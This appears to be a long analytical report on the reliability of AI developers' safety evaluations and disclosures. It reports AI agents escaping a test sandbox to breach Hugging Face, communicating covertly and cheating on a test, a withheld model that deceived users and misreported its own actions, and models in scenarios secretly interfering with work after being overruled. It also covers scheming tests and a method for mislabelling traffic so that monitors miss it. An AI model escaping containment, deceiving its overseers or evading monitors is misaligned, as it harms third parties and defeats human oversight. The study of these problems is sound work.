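The surveys can't show how often developers test several versions and publish only the best result. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. The leaderboard measures people's preferences rather than safety. But an outside organisation runs it, so people outside the developers could see some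 of the versions that were later discarded.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions under disguised names and published a score only for the one they chose. They traced 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The researchers found no private versions from universities. The conference version of the paper adds that the developer with 27 versions then made one public, and it ranked second.

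Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of publishing only the best version by simulating a developer whose versions score randomly around an average of 1,200. They report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain is about $1.5\sigma$ with 10 versions and $1.9\sigma$ with 20, so the first figure implies a $\sigma$ of about 65 points and the second about 27. The simulation shows that a developer gains from having more versions, but the size of the gain depends on $\sigma$, which the researchers had to assume.

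They also ran two experiments on the real leaderboard. In the first, they entered the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, they entered two versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

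LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary and pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. They estimated that a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. They also denied favouring large companies, writing that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that they had helped Cohere itself test nine such models in 2025.

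The two sides are partly discussing different advantages, one of which is luck. If the margins of error in Cohere's first experiment are the usual 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes reduce this error, so LMArena is right that the benefit of luck fades, but it may last through the launch, when a high ranking gets the most publicity.

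The other advantage lasts because, if the versions really differ, the developer can pick the one voters like best, and new votes will confirm the choice. LMArena approves of this because it helps developers find their best model. But the version voters prefer may not be the best one for a hospital or a bank, and the discarded scores would have shown buyers how much picking the top version raised the published score. Willison, who blogs about AI software, was disappointed that the operators' first reply on social media didn't address this cherry-picking.

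Private testing can also help a developer train for the leaderboard, because each added version collects more of the visitors' prompts. Cohere's share of these prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so this result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out a smaller gain.

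Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score that was high by chance. The provisional label would temporarily show that the developer had tested many versions, but LMArena would not reveal the other versions' scores.

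Developers run most safety tests in-house, where outsiders can't count the versions tested. The Arena case shows that well-known developers have tested many versions and published one, so a buyer can't assume that a published score came from the only attempt. In the earlier calculation, when unsafe developers had ten hidden attempts, a published pass was almost no evidence that a developer was safe. The Arena case doesn't prove that developers publish only their best safety results, and the reward for a high leaderboard ranking may be larger than the reward for a good safety result.

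### Reassuring wording and changing commitments

A developer can publish a bad result and still leave most readers with a good impression. Simula gives an example from the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this, but Simula thinks it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. Journals similarly presented the results of the 11 antidepressant trials too favourably.

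Readers need the rates behind a sevenfold increase as well as the ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would matter much less than one from 10% to 70%. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the result, which it could have omitted. Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It judged that Anthropic told readers more than OpenAI or Google did about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. However, Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about leaked questions that it used to include.

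Developers set the danger thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so they can also change the standard by which readers judge a result. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether readers could learn of each substantive change from the company's own changelog or announcement.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account, and these eight contained 392 changes of substance:

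| What the company's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general area in which something changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them. Google DeepMind's announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened", so a reader could miss that one threshold had lost its numerical example. That threshold originally concerned AI that substantially accelerated research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The new version referred only to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

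Zhu reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, and counting each of those as a strengthening lowers the share to about 48%. New commitments aren't necessarily as important as the ones they replace, so neither percentage shows whether the frameworks got weaker overall. How clearly companies disclosed the changes is more informative. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. This difference could be deliberate, or changelog writers may just be more interested in what they have added.

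The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. On a sample of 50 items, two other Claude models put the share of changes not clearly identified at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in Zhu's coding. Most disagreements were about whether an account described a change clearly or only mentioned the general area.

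A marked-up copy showing every edit would avoid most of this uncertainty. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which it clearly identified only 28 of 86 changes. Quiet changes to a threshold are a particular problem for pre-release tests, because a company that passes may have changed the threshold without readers noticing.

### Whether fuller publication indicates safety

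None of these surveys measured how safe the models were, so they can't show directly whether developers that publish more are safer. In Wan and colleagues' scores, publishing more correlates with other factors, many of which have little connection to safety.

A company's business model seems to matter most to how much it publishes. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the rest. Business customers take on some of the legal risk of the models they use, so they have reason to ask for documents. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, for a small model that cost about $10 million to build. IBM had less to protect than a company with a leading model, and a small model is probably less dangerous regardless of how much its developer publishes.

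Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, so size doesn't simply explain the scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Effort also matters, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers.

Legal exposure can both discourage and encourage disclosure. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to hide where they got their training data. Companies that had signed all or part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11 points higher than the others. The code probably didn't cause the difference, because it came out during the survey. Companies more willing to disclose information may also have been more willing to sign.

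Thirteen companies are too few to separate these influences statistically, let alone to find a remaining effect of safety. To look for one, researchers would have to run the same safety tests on every company's model and compare the results with the transparency scores. Until they do, a high score is evidence that a buyer will be able to check the developer's claims, but not that the claims are true.

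A low score is also ambiguous. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI got no points for risk reporting. A company may publish nothing because it has bad results to hide, as buyers should assume under the unravelling argument, or because it thinks its customers don't care, as might be true of a service that makes pictures. A developer that reports its setbacks can also look worse than one that doesn't, and if buyers penalise such reporting, developers will do less of it. Simula, for example, could criticise Anthropic's wording only because Anthropic had published the numbers.

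### Reasons for withholding

Developers give three main reasons for withholding information. The first is that sample questions from a weapons test, or a detailed account of how testers got the most out of the model, might help an attacker. This is a good reason to withhold some of the content, but not the number of questions, the margin of error or the experts' scores. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier published an example from a biology test with the sensitive parts removed.

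Test leakage is a similar concern, because published questions may end up in the training data of later models. This is a strong reason to withhold a whole test but a weak reason to withhold a single example. No company in Wan and colleagues' survey disclosed how many test questions were already in its training data, and concern about leakage doesn't explain this, because a company could publish that number without revealing any questions.

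Trade secrets are the broadest reason developers give for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same brief statement about protecting its competitive position for 27 of the 100 items. Google's explanations were more specific. For example, it argued that competitors could work out its methods by combining the amount of computing power used in training with other details. This is plausible. IBM and Writer disclose that figure, but they don't have leading models to protect. The argument concerns how a company builds a model, so it is a much less convincing reason to withhold the results of a sabotage test.

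Companies can sometimes disclose more than these arguments suggest. Eight of the 13 described how they protect their models' weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for not disclosing other items. Where details are too sensitive to publish, Reed and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent third party, which would state publicly whether the developer had followed good practice. Under STREAM, such a statement can replace the details. Buyers would then have to trust the third party, and that trust could weaken if the developer chose and paid it, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors.

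A developer could publish that a test took place and how many versions it tried without revealing a dangerous method, a test question or much about how it built the model. None of the three reasons therefore justifies hiding either fact.

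## Pre-release findings compared with what happened

Surveys of system cards can't show whether the reported test results predicted how models later behaved. To check that, outsiders need cases where they can compare a developer's test results with a later event. A few such cases occurred in 2026, most of them at OpenAI. In the most serious one, the models caused harm while OpenAI was still testing them.

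### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to IM1, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

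| Date (2026) | Event | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff open an incident after an outage; the hacking tests later resume | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | An unidentified AI agent did it |
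| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Whose models did it |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full account | Staff had seen signs in May |

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the same month, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. If they had breached only that cluster, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

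OpenAI first described the main model as a "pre-release" model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but its August account described the model as internal-only. Buyers can expect a system card for a pre-release model, but not for one that never leaves the company. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists other revisions, including a later statement that OpenAI's Astra model was not involved. It defends such changes as long as they are dated and made openly, a standard that many of the framework revisions Zhu traced did not meet.

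So there was no published passing result for IM1 that the incident could contradict. But OpenAI had relevant evidence in its own records. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to IM1, it found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their tools and looked for hidden files, and that training had rewarded this. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

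The disclosure models treat a developer as one person who either has a bad result or doesn't. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about it. A rule requiring the company to publish every result would have had little effect on evidence that nobody had recognised as important.

The choice of test tasks also mattered. ExploitGym, the test that the agents were taking, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. A test with only solvable tasks would probably have missed most of this behaviour, and an average over all 898 would have understated how common it was on the unsolved ones.

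The scores would not have revealed it either. Most of the agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating, but they continued attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so days of hacking added nothing to their scores.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If a model attacked in 5% of runs without those protections, a test of the finished product might measure a rate below 0.05%. That figure would be accurate for customers but far too low for OpenAI's own laboratory. The test was the more dangerous setting in this case, while most worries about evaluation awareness concern models that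 behave well in tests and badly in use.

OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation with this kind of behaviour in mind. No score in a system card measures whether a company monitors its riskiest tests, which is part of how careful it is.

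Later investigations found that OpenAI's agents had also made unauthorised attempts on systems of the United Nations and the Australian government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic had similar incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, after which it raised its estimate of alignment risk in September. Pre-release tests can protect customers but not third parties harmed by the tests themselves.

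### A model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

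The public learned that OpenAI had scrapped the GPT-6.1 Astra launch over safety concerns, but few other details. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name. Without the scores or the pass mark, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.1 failed to meet a standard OpenAI had set in advance or OpenAI decided what was acceptable after seeing the results.

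Shelving a finished model costs a company money, so it is better evidence of care than a published list of principles. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. A careless company might have made the same decision under that pressure.

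Another, less obvious problem is that a developer can shelve a model for failing only if it has produced one that fails. Suppose that, in the first section's example, careful developers shelve 90% of the models that fail and careless developers shelve 30%.

| What a buyer learns | Probability that the developer is careless |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| A model failed | 58% |
| A model failed and the developer shelved it | 32% |
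| A model failed and the developer released it anyway | 91% |

Failing the test counts against a developer and shelving the model counts in its favour, and the two almost cancel out. A buyer who knew nothing beforehand should therefore hardly change its view of a developer that does both, but should think far worse of one that fails the same test and releases the model anyway. These numbers are invented, and the result would be more favourable to OpenAI if careless developers almost never shelved models.

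No customer used GPT-6.1, so nobody will find out whether it would have caused harm. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later GPT-6 versions. If a successor passes the same two evaluations, it will have passed on at least the second attempt. Buyers know about the first attempt in this case, but they can't tell whether the extra training removed the deception or only improved the model's behaviour on those evaluations.

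Concern about a model's abilities can change how a developer handles it without stopping a release. In August, OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards partly because of what its upcoming Astra model could do, separately from the Hugging Face incident. It began to require monitoring of Astra-class models' reasoning whenever they used tools, because their hacking abilities might be critical. For models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, it required this only during training and evaluation with tools.

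### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Incidents at one company are weak evidence of whether its competitors are safer. Running the same tests on several companies' models gives a better comparison. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, which were already on sale, with some external safeguards relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day.

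The exercise covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Different models came out ahead on different tests:

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping simulated users do harm | Anthropic | o3 and Sonnet 4 most cautious; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often too permissive |
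| Open-ended search for harmful outputs | Anthropic | o3 no better than the Claude models |
| Obeying the operator over the user | OpenAI | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini ahead, mostly because of grading errors |
| Avoiding false statements about people | OpenAI | Claude models made few errors but often refused to answer |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 best; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini worse |

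The first two rows cover misuse tests that Anthropic ran. In the first, a version of Claude Opus 4 held long conversations with each model, based on 250 prepared prompts. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times without a prepared list, mostly through short exchanges. Changing the auditor was enough to remove o3's advantage. Anthropic's summary of the results describes both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as the Claude models, but its detailed findings group o4-mini with the models that were worse on many measures, including misuse.

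Some disagreements are about what counts as a good answer. On OpenAI's factual tests, which didn't let models look anything up, the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more false ones. A hospital might prefer the refusals and a marketing agency the answers, so the results don't show which model is safer for both.

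Other differences came from the test software. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of how well models could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how well each model could work with Anthropic's set-up. A model can therefore look safer because it works poorly with unfamiliar software.

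Each company reported some excellent results for the other's models. The testers may well have been fair, but the design of the tests is another explanation. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios, and its test of conflicting instructions, by searching for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. Tests like these are hardest on the models their makers know best, so a rival's model has an advantage. Neither company claimed to be making an exact comparison.

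The scheming results are the most useful for comparing differences between developers with differences among each developer's own models. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times on each model and found "almost no difference between providers". Within each company, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates. A buyer would have learned almost nothing about scheming from knowing which company made a model, but the choice of model within that company could have made a large difference.

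A few large gaps between models did appear in both companies' tests. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests, and OpenAI found the same two models easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models. The two companies wrote their tests separately, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the weakness was real.

### Comparisons in 2026

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a larger comparison using its open-source auditing tool. Anthropic ran 181 scenarios on each of ten models, using one auditor model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored every transcript. Using judges from different companies reduces the risk that Claude models score well because another Claude model is judging them, although Anthropic wrote the tool and most of its scenarios.

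Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were the strongest of the ten models and performed about equally well. Newer models did better than older ones on most measures. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did. The order again depended on the measure. GPT models, for example, were the least likely to take drastic action nobody had asked for.

Each model's 1,086 scores come from the same 181 scenarios, so they are far from independent. If those scenarios suit one model, adding more judges won't reveal it. Anthropic had also rewritten many scenarios to make them more realistic, partly by making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Some models then took less unprompted action, which Anthropic thinks is probably because they missed the opportunity, so a better score after such a change doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

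*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how models from the same developer differ. The researchers ran one scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. In it, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. Its managers have overruled it, and it has the access needed to interfere. The table counts runs in which the model changed or blocked the work without permission, whether or not it told anyone.

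| Developer | Runs with interference, out of 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5: 8; Opus 4.6: 13; Opus 4.7: 2; Opus 4.8: 5; Sonnet 4.6: 11 | 39% |
| DeepSeek | V4: 8 | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 8 | 68% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6: 11 | 55% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 5; GPT-5.5: 7 | 30% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 3 | 15% |

Anthropic's own models range from 10% to 65%, a spread of 55 percentage points. The developers' averages range from 15% to 68%, which is about the same. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is too large to be luck, since their 95% margins of error (43% to 82% and 3% to 30%) don't overlap. Most of the smaller differences could be luck, and Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. (Their text calls Grok's rate the lowest overall, although the figure they give for Opus 4.7 is lower.)

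The four successive versions of Opus scored 40%, 65%, 10% and 25%. A buyer who picked Anthropic because of one version's score could not have relied on the next version scoring similarly, which is a reason to retest every version.

The results change if only secret interference counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and the other ten models in none. Those ten can't be ranked on this measure, though they may still differ. A model that secretly interfered 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of not doing so in any of 20 runs.

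Gemini's result is hard to interpret because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. Other models might have done as badly in a scenario adapted to them. Gemini's output also mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so recognising a possible test didn't clearly change its behaviour, but the sample is small.

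In pre-release testing, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed sabotage by an early version of Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues also saw no secret sabotage by Opus 4.5, but it interfered openly in 8 of 20 runs. The findings are compatible because the institute was looking for sabotage of the research, while Lynch and colleagues also counted openly pausing it. But a company would have been wrong to conclude from the institute's finding that the model follows instructions.

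Even a single model can behave in opposite ways in the same situation. In another of the group's scenarios, a company founder tries to hide a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 helped him mislead investors in one run, refused in another, and warned the investors without telling him in a third.

### Whether rankings survive a change of test

In principle, a regulator could solve part of this problem by making every developer take the same test. The ranking would be fair only in that everyone faced the same questions, and another reasonable test might rank the developers differently. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) examines this for social bias, where many tests already exist, by applying ten of them to ten leading models.

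The study measures agreement with a statistic called Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the tests rank the models identically. For six of the tests, $W$ was 0.16. Six completely random rankings would give an average of about

$$\frac{1}{6}\approx0.17$$

so the tests agreed no more than chance would predict.

The social bias tests seem to measure different things under the same name. To check whether they disagreed because the leading models are now too similar to rank, the study added six weaker models. Most of the tests then found bigger differences between models, so they could detect differences where these existed. But they still didn't agree on the order, even among the six weaker models alone, and only a third of the tests ranked the weaker models as more biased. Alignment is a broader and less settled idea than social bias, so there is little reason to expect alignment tests to agree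 better, though this study didn't include any.

Rankings can also change when the test stays the same. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran safety benchmarks on small open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families while varying settings such as the prompt's wording, the number of worked examples and how the model generated its answers. For a given model and benchmark, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 54% of the mean score.

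The study separates the effect of the settings from the effect of the choice of model on four benchmarks. On three of them, the settings explained more of the variation. The ratio was 3.8 for BBQ, a bias test, and 2.4 for XSTest, which checks for excessive refusals. It was about 15 for ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, but the three models differed so little there that the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 249. On TruthfulQA, the choice of model mattered more. Larger commercial models may be less sensitive to such settings. Even so, a developer that picks its own settings can move up a ranking without changing its model.

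The evidence supports using these comparisons to find large weaknesses, especially when testers working separately find the same one, but not to choose between two leading developers based on a small difference in their results.

### Why the cases don't give a false pass rate

The share of unsafe models that pass the tests, or the false pass rate, cannot be calculated from incidents alone, because it also depends on how many unsafe models the tests stopped. Suppose that ten models pass and one of them later causes serious harm. Outsiders see one incident, but the false pass rate would be 10% if the tests had also stopped nine unsafe models and 100% if they had stopped none.

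Both calculations assume that the nine models without an incident are safe, but nobody knows whether they are, or how a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 would have behaved in use. The Hugging Face incident was by far the most serious of these cases, but it fits the calculation badly because its main model was never a candidate for release and so neither passed nor failed a release test. The few remaining events involve different models and kinds of harm, and no two developers used the same pass mark. Planted-fault experiments avoid these problems because the researchers know which models are faulty.

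People also use some models far more than others. If two models each cause a serious incident once in 10 million tasks, the one that performs a billion tasks will cause about 100, while the one that performs a million has a 90% chance of causing none. A company that runs many hacking tests with reduced safeguards will also have more chances of an incident like OpenAI's than one that sells a chatbot and tests it lightly, though the second company may just know less about its model.

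Comparing published incidents is even less reliable. Suppose a careful developer has four incidents in a year, and notices and publishes all of them. A careless developer has 20, notices five and publishes two. A buyer who counted public incidents would conclude that the careless developer was twice as safe.

OpenAI's case shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Rai reports that the company was reviewing its newer models' behaviour in tests and said it might find more incidents. If it does, its count of incidents will rise because it is searching harder, even if its models have improved. A rival that did no such review would have no such incidents to announce.

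The circumstances of a disclosure can help a little in judging how open a developer is. OpenAI's admission in July is weak evidence of openness, because Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and might have identified the source itself. OpenAI had more choice about revealing in August that its staff had seen signs in May. However, METR and Redwood Research were conducting an independent investigation and published their findings the same day, so OpenAI may have expected the information to come out.

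Developers could make incident counts more useful by also publishing how many runs they monitored, what the models were doing and which safeguards were on. Anthropic did part of this when it reported the share of monitored completions in which Mythos 5.1 worked around its controls. Such a rate still depends on how many incidents the monitors miss. Developers could measure that by adding records of staged incidents to their logs and counting how many the monitors flag.

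## Outside testing and disclosure rules

In most of the 2026 cases, the developer held the evidence and chose when to release it. Outsiders can get it sooner if the developer lets them test its models and inspect its records, or if a law requires the developer to hand over results. Both arrangements became more common in 2026. How far readers can trust a clean report from an outsider depends on details that few of them check, such as who picked the tests and whether the developer could have stopped the report.

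### Tests of a finished model

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release, and that they could send the model prompts but saw little of the company's internal systems. The developer decides whether to invite them. Anthropic and Google promise outside tests "as appropriate" in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of the developers, describes how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". These conditions let a developer that expects a bad result decide against a test.

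Government institutes choose their own tests and are publicly funded, so they have less reason than a hired firm to please the developer. But the UK AI Security Institute needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The institute published its own study of sabotage, but readers learned of its unfavourable finding about Mythos 5 and safety research from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic would have faced few consequences for omitting that finding unless the institute then published it.

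Nine countries and the European Union share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July. Common methods might reduce disagreement between tests, but they don't give evaluators access to models.

Specialist organisations can have less freedom than governments. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, does narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. There is no sign that Anthropic has refused, but readers of a favourable review can't rule out that it blocked others. If a developer hired five testers on these terms, each as accurate as the test in the running example, and let only one pass be published, there would still be a 28% chance that the developer was unsafe.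 The chance is the same when a developer secretly runs the test five times itself and reports only one pass.

Even an honest test of the final version can come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of its training and in more than 20% later. A model can also learn to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning, so the released version may not show them.

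An especially worrying example is a reward-seeking model at Anthropic called "Hacker-Opus". It was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment. An outside evaluator who ran only those tests would also have passed the model.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried assessing companies instead of single models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public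 report, which came out in May.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It looked separately at whether agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

| | Evidence that agents could do it | Evidence that they would struggle |
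|---|---|---|
| Means | They finished some software projects that take experts days or weeks | They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
| Motive | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions | METR knew of no drastic attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | A person could disable or fool the monitoring systems | Models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, which monitors can read |

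METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but it fits the warning fairly well. One event doesn't show how reliable METR's method is.

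METR, an evaluator with unusually good access, gave little weight to tests of a model's tendencies, which make up much of the alignment chapter in a typical system card. It also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on actual incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR had needed approval for some earlier evaluations. The other terms favoured the companies. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact any such information about itself, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR states that the redactions it did not note removed some interesting supporting details but nothing important to its conclusions.

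METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It contested redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore learn a lot about the four developers as a group, but almost nothing about which is safest.

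The right to withdraw silently also protects companies that do badly. Suppose METR invites half of all developers, its assessment has the pass rates of the running example, and every company that fails withdraws. If withdrawals were public, readers should put the chance that such a company is unsafe at 84%. If withdrawals are silent, readers know only that the company is absent, and they should put the chance at about 40%, because most absent companies were never invited. This hurts the uninvited companies, because readers also put their chance of being unsafe at about 40%, when it is only 30%.

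### Evaluators inside the company

METR's evidence included the results of a visit to Anthropic in March. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside the company trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's traffic so that the monitors missed it. METR thought this flaw would be hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

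The researcher could plan the attack in notes that the monitors couldn't read, an advantage that current models lack. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had read the notes. The same attack would therefore be very hard for a model that has to plan in writing that monitors can read.

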